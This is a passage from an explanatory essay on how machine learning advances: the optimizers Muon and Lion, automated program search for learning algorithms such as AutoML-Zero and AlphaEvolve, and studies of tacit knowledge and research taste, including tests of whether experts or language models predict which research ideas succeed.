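The last column shows the drop in loss predicted from the gradient when each update is scaled to stretch no input by more than a factor of 1. The orthogonalized update gives the largest predicted drop. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) showed in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* that this is true in general. They argued that several optimizers take the step with the steepest drop in loss for a given step size, but measure size differently. Adam without its averages limits the largest change to any single weight. The orthogonalized update limits the largest stretch, which makes sense because the stretch controls how much a step can change the layer's output.

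They also found that Shampoo, an older optimizer, makes exactly this update if it keeps no record of past gradients. Computing the update directly is slow, so their appendix recommended repeating a simple calculation that changes each stretch as follows:

new stretch = 1.5 × old stretch − 0.5 × (old stretch)³

Dividing the example matrix by 3 makes its stretches 1 and 0.333. The 1 stays the same, and the 0.333 becomes 0.481, then 0.666, 0.852, 0.969 and 0.999. The calculation needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly.

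A few weeks later Keller Jordan turned the idea into a practical optimizer, which *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes. He was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Muon improved the training speed by 35% in October 2024, and the next 12 records, set by seven different people, also used it. Jordan thought this was better evidence than a normal paper. Each Muon step takes longer than an AdamW step, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per step could take the record by switching back.

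Experiments supplied many of the details. Muon works better when it applies momentum before orthogonalizing and treats the three main matrices of an attention layer separately. The input and output layers do better with AdamW, which theory explains for the input layer but apparently not for the output layer. Jordan also tuned the numbers in the repeated calculation for speed, and found that the final stretches could be off by up to 30% without harming training. The write-up's first suggested explanation for why orthogonalizing helps is "It just is", with a citation to the Shazeer paper that credits divine benevolence.

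Those details probably made the difference. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers had tried orthogonalized updates in 2015 and 2016. Another group tried them in 2022, applying momentum after orthogonalizing, and found that well-tuned momentum did better. Theory had pointed to a promising kind of update, but researchers needed a well-run contest to find a version worth using.

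Large developers soon adopted Muon. Kimi K2 was trained with a variant called MuonClip, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), and *Turbo-Muon* (2025) lists GLM-4.5 as another model trained with Muon. PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, now includes it. Early reports described a twofold gain over AdamW, but the gain shrank in better-tuned comparisons, and *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) found no significant advantage in its own tests.

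The theory that led to Muon may not be the reason it works. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) replaced the equal stretches with random ones, or inverted them so that the weakest directions received the largest changes. These variants did about as well as Muon, but they should have done worse if equal stretches were the reason for its success. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) reports a test on models with 14 million parameters, in which one of the variants reached a loss of 3.083 on mathematical text, against 3.086 for Muon and 3.102 for AdamW.

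Shumaylov and colleagues think Muon succeeds because it makes good step sizes easier to guarantee, but *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) still attributes its success mainly to evening out how much each update stretches different directions. Theory suggested Muon, as it did μP, but researchers still disagree about why Muon works, as they do about batch normalization.

### Is a theory of deep learning forming?

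Simon and colleagues made the fullest case in April 2026 that a scientific theory of neural networks is on its way, and they named it learning mechanics. They think networks are unusually good subjects for such a theory because researchers know the exact rule by which a network changes and can record every number in it, which nobody can do with a brain.

One of their best examples is the limit on the step size, which is 2 divided by the steepest curvature of the loss. The curvature is constant in the taxi model but changes as a neural network trains. When researchers use all the data at every step, the steepest curvature tends to rise until it reaches 2 divided by the step size and then hover there. With a step size of 0.01, it settles near 200. The simple theory predicts that training should blow up at about that point, but it usually continues.

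Theorists found that once the curvature passes the limit, the parameters start to swing back and forth, and the swings push them towards a flatter region, which lowers the curvature. Equations based on this account closely predict the path that real networks take. The theory came after the pattern it explains, but unlike the first account of batch normalization, it also makes new predictions that experiments can test.

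Simon and colleagues also point to similarities between very different networks. Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If the architecture matters so little, a fairly simple theory might cover both.

Their own paper contains the best evidence against them. They write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science" and that theory plays little part in daily practice. Their open problems include why Adam and Muon outperform plain gradient descent on language models, and what makes an optimizer good in general. The account of curvature is most complete for training on all the data at once, whereas developers use random batches and optimizers like Adam.

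Sceptics add that researchers have tried for decades without finding such a theory, and that the networks they understand are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues answer that major sciences also took decades, and that partial theories are already useful. μP is good evidence that partial theories are useful. The comparison with other sciences is weaker, because it shows only that a long delay doesn't rule out success.

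Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and they expect the main advances to come from people working with AI. They give little evidence for this. The features that make them optimistic also suit an automated researcher, which could propose an equation, train a network and compare the two entirely on a computer.

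## Programs that discover learning algorithms

Computers were writing and testing small learning algorithms long before language models could do research. In program search, software generates pieces of code, such as optimizers, tests each one and keeps those that score best. Unlike hyperparameter search, which can only change the settings of an existing method, program search can change the method itself.

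Every program search needs:

- a language, meaning the set of operations that a program may use;
- a way to vary programs, such as adding or deleting a line at random;
- a cheap test, usually a short training run on a small model;
- a selection rule that decides which programs to keep and vary further.

If a search started from plain gradient descent, one random change might turn the gradient, g, into g × g. This is never negative, so subtracting it could never raise the parameter, whichever way the loss slopes. A short training run would give the program a terrible score without anyone needing to work out why it failed.

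### Early searches and the random search test

The field became popular through the search for neural network architectures. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), this search became a mainstream subject after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google got competitive results on standard image and text benchmarks. They trained one neural network to write descriptions of others, using 800 GPUs for several weeks. The architecture they found for text is the "NAS" model that did worse than a well-tuned LSTM in Melis and colleagues' comparison.

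Zoph and Le then helped to apply the idea to optimizers in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Bello, Zoph and colleagues, 2017). The paper described an update rule as a series of choices: two quantities, such as the gradient and its running average, a function to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. A neural network made the choices, and when a rule scored well in a test, the network became more likely to write similar ones. Each test used the rule to train a two-layer image network for five passes through the data, which took less than ten minutes. The experiments allowed between a million and 100 billion possible rules, and a search usually converged within a day on 100 ordinary processors.

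Many of the best rules depend on whether the gradient has the same sign as its running average. One, PowerSign, multiplies the gradient by e (about 2.72) if the signs agree and divides it by e if they don't. Another, AddSign, doubles the gradient if the signs agree and sets it to zero if they don't. The new rules raised a larger network's accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.4 percentage points.

A good result from a search doesn't show that the search method is better than random choice. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared leading architecture searches with random choice. Earlier papers had made this comparison too, but on the Penn Treebank text benchmark one had tried a single random architecture and another only eight. Li and Talwalkar used a form of successive halving that keeps the best quarter in each round, and tried more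 than 300 architectures in the same computing time as DARTS, a leading method.

| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 |
| ENAS's architecture, retrained with DARTS's code | 58.6 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 |
| Random search, stopping bad runs early | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 |
| A design by people | 54.4 |

With shared weights, a shortcut ENAS and DARTS also use, all the candidates use one set of weights, so each doesn't have to be trained from scratch. Random search with shared weights beat every automated method in the table, although a repeat with new seeds reached only 56.5. Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 recent papers on architecture search and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

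If random choices do nearly as well as an elaborate search, many of the candidates must be good. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the people who chose the building blocks.

### Starting from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, deliberately chose a language in which good programs are rare. The language had 65 operations, all simple enough to learn by the end of high school and none specific to machine learning. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers. All three started empty.

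The search imitated evolution:

1. Remove the oldest program from the population.
2. Pick a few programs at random and choose the best of them.
3. Copy it with one random change, such as a new instruction or a different input to an old one.
4. Test the copy, add it to the population and start again.

Even when the team limited random search to the necessary operations, only about one program in 10 million matched a hand-written method for fitting a simple linear formula. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient on that task, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder, because it can build on small improvements instead of having to find a complete working program in one try.

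The best-known result is that an evolutionary search rediscovered backpropagation, the standard method of calculating a network's gradient by working backwards from its error. Real and colleagues generated data with small "teacher" networks that had random weights. When they used one teacher, the search wrote the teacher's weights into the program. With 100 teachers, no fixed set of weights would work, and the search produced a two-layer network that learned by backpropagation. But for this experiment the team allowed only operations that such a network uses, and set the length of each part of the program to match a known solution.

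They removed those restrictions for a test on small photographs. The winning program told pairs of categories apart with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network designed by people. It added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients and combined the weights from different stages of training, all techniques researchers already knew. A two-layer network is a weak baseline, though, and the language could not express the methods that the best image models relied on.

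The programs also adapted to their tasks. When training was short, all 30 searches produced programs with a step size that shrinks over time, but only 3 of 30 did so when training was ten times as long. On tasks with ten categories, 24 of 30 searches produced programs that calculate the step size from the average of the weights. Real and colleagues didn't know why this method works.

### How Google found Lion

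Lion was the first well-known optimizer to come out of a program search. Chen, Liang and colleagues found it at Google and described it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). They used a similar evolutionary search with 45 mathematical functions, but started from AdamW instead of an empty program. Good programs were rare in this language too, and the best of 2 million random ones was much worse than AdamW.

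The software tested each program by using it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. By the end, about nine in ten repeated an earlier program's calculation, so the software could reuse the old score. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days. As a check, the team ran another search that could change only AdamW's constants. It had four times the computing power but did significantly worse, so the gain came from changes to the method as well as better settings.

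A program search can overfit the small task it uses for testing, just as a model can overfit its training data. Chen and colleagues checked the leading programs of two searches on a task about 500 times larger. In one search, results on the larger task began to worsen after only 15% of the search, even though scores on the small task kept rising. In the other, this happened after 90%, and the best program was better. To find programs that would work on larger tasks, the team tested the promising ones on a task 10 times larger than the original. If a program beat the baseline, they then tested it on a task 100 times larger than the original. The models they cared about were more than 10,000 times larger.

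The winning program was a mess. Software removed the lines that had no effect on the result, which typically made up about 70% of a program by the end of a search. People did the rest:

- They deleted a hyperbolic cosine because the program overwrote its result before using it.
- They took out an arcsine and a limit on the gradient, and found that the program worked just as well.
- They noticed that three lines divided a number by its own absolute value, which just gives its sign.
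- They merged two running averages into one.

The merger also changed the method slightly, so the published optimizer is partly the work of people. The program's two constants were 0.899 and 1.109. Rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, they are equivalent to a single average that keeps 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of its old value at each step. Without rounding, the product is 0.997, which gives the average a memory about three times as long.

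For a parameter θ with gradient g and running average m, Lion's update is:

θ ← θ − η(sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here η is the step size, and λ sets the weight decay, which shrinks the parameter a little at each step. The usual values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99.

Suppose m is −0.1, g is 0.2 and λ is 0. The weighted sum is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.07, and its sign is −1. Subtracting −η raises θ by one step size, although the positive gradient means this will increase the loss. The earlier negative gradients still outweigh the new one. The average m then moves to 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × 0.2 = −0.097. If the gradient stays at 0.2, θ rises for 30 steps before it starts to fall. This makes Lion slow to react to a real change, but it also stops a single unusual batch from reversing the direction of the update.

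Lion needs less memory than Adam because it stores one running average for each parameter instead of two. One image model needed 16 chips to train with AdamW but 8 with Lion. The team also compared Lion with other optimizers, including the two from 2017, by training image transformers and measuring their accuracy on ImageNet.

| Optimizer | Origin | 22 million parameters | 87 million parameters |
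|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | People | 78.89% | 80.12% |
| AMSGrad | People | 79.01% | 79.85% |
| PowerSign | Search | 77.36% | 78.95% |
| AddSign | Search | 77.37% | 78.50% |
| Lion | Search, simplified by people | 79.46% | 80.77% |
| Lion with β₁ and β₂ both 0.99 | Ablation | 78.19% | 79.90% |

PowerSign and AddSign came last. Bello and colleagues had chosen them using a tiny network of a different kind, so these optimizers may not suit transformers. The ablation shows that Lion needs two different values of β. The earlier search could not have found this, because its language had no way to change how the running average works.

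Lion's advantage was smaller on language models. In models with up to 7.5 billion parameters, Lion's loss was no lower than that of Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, though its average benchmark scores were slightly higher. Chen and colleagues considered the loss arguably the more reliable measure. They also expected Lion to do no better than AdamW with batches of fewer than 64 examples. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, warns that anything discovered on small tasks needs especially careful testing at other sizes.

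### The theory that came afterwards

Nobody designed Lion to have a theoretical guarantee, but eight months after its release, Lizhang Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) at the University of Texas at Austin supplied one. *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* showed that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every parameter between −1/λ and 1/λ.

The limit follows from the update. The sign is at most 1 in size, so it can push a parameter away from zero by at most η. Weight decay pulls the parameter back by η × λ × θ, which is larger than η whenever θ is above 1/λ. For example, if λ is 10 and a parameter is at 0.15, the sign pushes it away from zero by at most η and weight decay pulls it back by 1.5 × η, so it has to move towards zero. When Lizhang Chen and colleagues trained an image network with λ = 10, all the parameters were between −0.1 and 0.1 within about 200 steps.

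Proving that Lion then finds a good solution was harder, because the loss can rise along the way, as it does in the example where θ moves in the wrong direction. The team found a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that combines the loss, the parameters and the running averages, and never rises once the parameters are within their limits. The argument is simplest for infinitely small steps. The researchers say they found the function by working backwards from two inequalities "with some guesswork", so the theory also involved some trial and error.

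Raising λ speeds up training at first, and should not raise the final training loss until the limits are too tight to include the best solution. In an experiment on small photographs, the loss began to rise once λ passed about 0.56.

The theory also covers a family of optimizers that replace the sign function with other functions. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows that Muon belongs to this family, and that with weight decay it limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. A theory written for an optimizer found by program search thus helped explain one that people designed. The theory does not explain why Lion beat AdamW on image transformers.

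### A learning rule that is itself a network

A more recent search at Google DeepMind produced a rule that, unlike Lion, is too long to read. The rule is for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a video game. Most rules of this kind specify what the agent should predict, often how much reward each move will eventually bring, and how it should learn from its mistakes. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), tried to discover both from data.

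Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) described a much larger attempt in *Nature*. Their agents chose moves and also made extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, used the agents' predictions and rewards to calculate the loss for training them. It began with random parameters, so at first the agents learned nothing useful. The system measured how well the agents did, worked out how to change each of the meta-network's parameters to help them learn better, and repeated this with many agents in different games.

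This differs from evolution because the system calculates a direction of improvement instead of trying random changes. The calculation needs a lot of computing resources because it takes the gradient of a process that itself uses gradients. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reduced the memory it needs by more than a factor of ten.

Oh and colleagues trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then froze it and used it to train new agents on two sets of tasks left out of its training, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added those tasks to the search for a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks and worked well in games not used in the search. Adding more varied and complex games to the search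 improved the rule.

The search needed a great deal of computing power and experience. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, and Disco57 reached its best version after about 34 billion steps of play. *GREMLIN* also describes a much smaller version of the procedure, which used about 225 million steps and agents that receive a few numbers instead of images.

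Nobody can read the meta-network the way they can read Lion's two lines. Oh and colleagues studied it from the outside and found that the extra predictions picked up important events in the near future, such as large rewards. They know that the rule works and something about when it works, but they can't derive it from principles.

### Language models as a source of changes

Most random changes to a program are wasted. In the search for Lion, invalid programs would have swamped the search if the software hadn't filtered them out. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, instead uses language models to write the changes. These models can produce sensible edits to many lines at once, in an ordinary programming language.

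*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe how people use AlphaEvolve. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. AlphaEvolve then prompts a language model to improve some of the better programs so far. It runs and scores the new programs and saves the best correct ones for later prompts. It also keeps some variety among the saved programs, for example by letting separate groups evolve, so that the search is less likely to get stuck.

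Google DeepMind reported that a rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to computers recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also reported that AlphaEvolve made one matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of training time, which is why the overall saving was small. Both changes freed up computing power for other experiments, but neither made a model learn more from its data.

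*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search for learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. In one standard approach, a program tracks its regret, meaning how much better it would have done with other moves, and plays those moves more often. AlphaEvolve produced a variant that discounts past results according to how volatile they are, and this variant beat the best existing methods.

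Other groups soon built their own versions. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *OPTScientist* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to search for optimizers for language models. It limits the search to a purpose-built language that rules out badly formed optimizers but still includes the main ideas behind modern ones, because searches that allow any code produce many programs that don't run or that nobody can check, while searches with only a few options find little more than variations on known methods.

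Some successors search for improvements to the search system itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list two in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system keeps new versions according to their scores on programming benchmarks. AIDE², from the company Weco, tests changes to the tools and instructions of an automated research loop and keeps those that score better. Both come closer to self-improving AI than Lion does, but people still chose the benchmarks, and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search process stay fixed.

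### Where people's understanding came in

Program search is good evidence that machine learning can succeed without theory. No theory led to the Lion optimizer, and people were already using it before anyone explained why it worked. But human knowledge shaped every one of these searches.

The language limits what a search can find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lacked the functions needed to build optimizers like Shampoo, so the search for Lion probably couldn't have found Shampoo's close relative Muon either. *OPTScientist*'s language does include Muon's central operation, but people had shown that the operation was useful before anyone added it to the language. AutoML-Zero's programs handled one example at a time, so its search could never have found batch normalization, which needs a batch of examples.

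Designing the test also takes judgement. It has to be small enough to run thousands of times and similar enough to the real task that the winning algorithms work there too. Bello and colleagues' test wasn't similar enough, at least for transformers, and Chen and colleagues needed larger tests to correct for the weaknesses of theirs. Defining the score can be harder still. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often didn't know exactly what they wanted until they had seen some results.

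People also had to interpret the winning programs. Real and colleagues looked for pieces of code that appeared in several independent searches, removed them to see what happened, and inserted them into simpler programs. They compared this to how biologists study genes. They also had to find places where a program's step size was good only by coincidence. For example, a program might set the step size to the square of some other number, giving a value that happened to suit one task but would be wrong for the next.

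A language model could now do some of this work, including choosing the operations and simplifying the result. That would reduce the need for people, but not necessarily the need for understanding, since the model learned from papers and code in which people explained what they knew. AutoML-Zero tested most directly how far a search can get without such knowledge, and it got only as far as beating a two-layer network. The more successful searches all started from something people had already worked out, and all used a score that a computer could calculate. Agents that have to choose the question and judge the answer themselves have done much less well.

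## Tacit knowledge in machine learning research

Even program search relied on people's judgement, which suggests an objection to the argument from success without theory. Skilled researchers may choose their trials using knowledge they can't put into words. If so, their trial and error isn't blind, people did understand something when they improved AI, and an automated researcher without that knowledge would waste most of its experiments.

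### What a short search has already ruled out

Suppose that ten hyperparameters allow nearly ten million combinations, of which 100 are good enough to publish. Someone who tried 20 combinations at random would have about one chance in 4,900 of finding a good one. To have an even chance with 20 tries, about 3.4% of the candidates need to be good:

1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 0.5

If there are only 100 good combinations, a researcher who succeeds half the time must be choosing from about 2,900 candidates, having ruled out more than 99.9% of the combinations before the first experiment.

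The researcher needs to know much less if good combinations are common. When only two settings matter and one combination in 16 is good, 20 random tries have a nearly three in four chance of finding a good one. The knowledge that shortens the search may also be entirely explicit. For example, the SmolLM3 team took its architecture from Llama 3.2, whose design anyone can look up. So the counting shows that researchers know a lot before they start, but it doesn't show that their knowledge is tacit.

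### Knowing how and knowing that

In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. A person can know the rules of chess and a lot of advice about good play, and still play badly. Ryle argued that skill can't consist of consulting rules in one's head, because it takes skill to pick the right rule and apply it well. If that skill also required consulting a rule, the process would never end.

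Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't explain how. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins credits Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge.

*Knowing Machines*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996), includes a study he wrote with Graham Spinardi that defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has made completely explicit, and that perhaps nobody can. Their example is riding a bicycle, which children learn by practice and not from a list of instructions. The definition covers both knowledge that somebody could still write down and knowledge that nobody can. A machine can't learn the second kind from instructions, though it might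 still learn it by practice.

### Lasers that would not work

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how laboratories learned to build a new gas laser. Higher gas pressure gives such a laser more power but makes the electric current likely to arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this with pulses too short for an arc to form, and announced the laser in 1970. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five in North America.

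Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Laboratories learned to build one by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had a working laser, or through people who had worked in one. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a detail missing from the instructions for building a laser. The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has more inductance, which slows sudden changes in current. The circuit diagram didn't show this, so someone working from it would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long. Those who had seen a working laser would instead build a metal frame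 to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. Another laboratory found them impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

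Some of the missing information was kept secret because the laboratories were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for others to do it. In other cases the builders didn't know which details mattered. One builder had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. The length of the wire is easy to state once somebody has noticed that it matters, so Collins's cases are better evidence that written instructions omit details than that those details can't be written down.

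MacKenzie and Spinardi found something similar among nuclear weapons designers. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, who said that even the best computer simulations needed experienced judgement. A new designer took five years to become useful, and one who had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook had given up. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the first American bomb but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, though much of that time went into producing plutonium in a country ruined by war. The designers also had a reason to stress their judgement, because some were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests.

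### Research taste

People in machine learning often call this kind of judgement "research taste". Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, define it as the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Rahimi was describing this taste when he attributed LeCun's skill to long experience with experiments, and he called people who quickly build such intuitions "a rare breed". But he also wanted them to teach it, so he must have thought they could put at least some of it into words.

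Taste is hard to measure because a successful researcher may also have better colleagues, more computers or more luck. In Bergstra and Bengio's experiments with deep belief networks, experts did only slightly better than random search, but they were just choosing settings. Choosing between research ideas might depend more on taste.

### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues tested this directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a language model's safety training, and removed the results. The task was to predict which method had won on more benchmarks.

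Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, most of whom had published on their topic. Each researcher spent about nine minutes on each prediction, and each group's prediction for a pair was its majority vote. The competing system was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, which Wen and colleagues trained further on 6,000 older pairs and combined with a program that searched for relevant papers. At least one idea in every test pair was newer than anything in GPT-4.1's original training data.

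| Who predicted | Number of pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts, by majority vote | 45 | 48.9% |
| The best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system, all published pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts did no better than a coin toss. They didn't share much of an intuition either. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins.

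The comparison between the experts and the system is uncertain because it used only 45 pairs. The system got 29 right and the experts 22, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. These pairs were also harder than average, since the system did much better on the full set. Its result on unpublished ideas, 21 of 33 pairs right, is weaker still, because someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each of those pairs compared a new idea with an existing method, so if most of the new ideas failed, always choosing the existing method might have done as well.

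The 77% on the full test is much stronger evidence, because chance can't explain it. Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system was relying on superficial clues. It didn't simply favour newer ideas, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't mislead it, but it somewhat favoured complicated and specialised methods. Across the 289 superficial features they examined, accuracy averaged 68.5% on pairs where a feature pointed to the wrong idea and 81.3% where it pointed to the right one.

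**GPT-4.1 learned more from outcomes than from explanations.** Before the extra training, it scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which slightly understates its performance. They showed it each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as right only if it was correct both times, and independent random guesses would pass that test only 25% of the time. Training on results alone raised the score to 77%. After training on explanations that the model had written itself, and that had led to the right answer, the score was 48%. The explanations were probably poor, since the model that wrote them was bad at the task. Still, the successful system can pick the better idea but can't explain its choice, which is close to Polanyi's description of human experts.

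### Ideas before and after the experiments

The experts in that test judged other people's ideas from short descriptions. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers test ideas in practice. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours testing their idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers from 1 to 10, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones other reviewers had given the ideas alone on the same scale.

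| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher on paper than the experts' ideas, but their scores then fell much more, a statistically significant difference. Their final scores were lower than those of the experts' ideas, but with only 43 projects that gap could be due to chance.

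Reviewers were bad at telling which ideas would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores given before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for the experts' ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. These figures are imprecise because the groups were small, and different reviewers gave the two sets of scores, but the figures fit the result of the prediction test.

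The experts did better at proposing ideas than at judging them. Their ideas kept most of their scores, perhaps because people who have run experiments tend to propose ones that can be run. Several AI ideas called for native speakers or other experts to rate large numbers of answers, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Another AI idea relied on part of a dataset that didn't exist. But removing the six projects in which automatic scoring replaced human ratings hardly changed the results, so impractical plans can explain only a small part of the gap. The experts' skill showed in doing the work rather than in commenting on it, which fits Ryle's account of skill.

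### Training models to have taste

In 2026 several groups tried to teach models to judge ideas. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as their measure of quality. They made about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. The model did as well on papers published after its training data ended. Models trained only on computer science papers also got better at judging papers in mathematics and physics.

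Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train another model to propose ideas. Three leading language models compared its proposals with those it had made before training, and chose the new ones 81.5% of the time. But the figure was 73% when the judge used in training was an ordinary language model that hadn't been trained on citations, so most of the gain didn't depend on the judge's citation training. Nobody tested the ideas by experiment, and Si and colleagues had found that AI ideas which impressed reviewers as written proposals did much worse in practice.

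Fashionable topics also attract more citations, and a paper can be widely cited without its method working especially well. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes other attempts that rely on how quickly papers gather citations or on institutions' decisions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses benchmark leaderboard results, which are a more direct measure of what worked. Its small trained models predicted winners at least as well as the leading general models, but it didn't establish how much such predictions would help someone choose what to work on.

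More capable models don't automatically acquire tacit judgement about research. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared models before and after training on institutions' past decisions about research. The training improved results in all 24 combinations of model and field. GPT-5.5, a newer general model, did not remove the need for this training. The study concludes that a model needs exposure to the outcomes that define a field's "tacit standard".

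Zhong and colleagues let six current language models choose what to propose in four research areas, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what human researchers went on to do. The models reached about 26% of the human level in matching the literature that people cited, and 18% in matching their ideas. They chose the same problems and general methods as people but rarely the same concrete plans.

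A low match isn't necessarily bad, since a model's proposals might include opportunities that everyone else missed. Zhong and colleagues checked this by asking experts to compare proposals with real papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers most on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. This is evidence against the unmatched proposals being missed opportunities, but only to the extent that experts can predict success from a proposal, and the earlier studies suggest they aren't good at it.

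### Can machines learn it?

Tacit knowledge could be a form of understanding that machines lack. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes Collins's view that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a society and not to any one person. People draw on it by taking part in that society, and Collins thought machines could not take part. On this account, a young researcher acquires taste by working among people who have it, much as the laser builders learned from visits. The weak proposals in *IdeaTaste* fit this account, since the models had learned a field's topics but not its researchers' sense of what to do next.

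Taste could also be pattern recognition. A researcher sees thousands of experiments succeed or fail and learns to recognise the promising ones, as Rahimi supposed LeCun had done. A machine could learn the same patterns from papers and experiment logs. Wen and colleagues' results fit this account better. Experts did not beat a coin toss, and a model overtook them just by studying past outcomes, which should not have happened if the experts had a deep hidden understanding of their field.

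That test covered only one part of taste, choosing between two finished ideas. The experts might have done much better if they could have run a small experiment, looked at the result and changed the plan, which is how they normally work. A fairer test would give experts and a program the same budget and let each choose a series of experiments.

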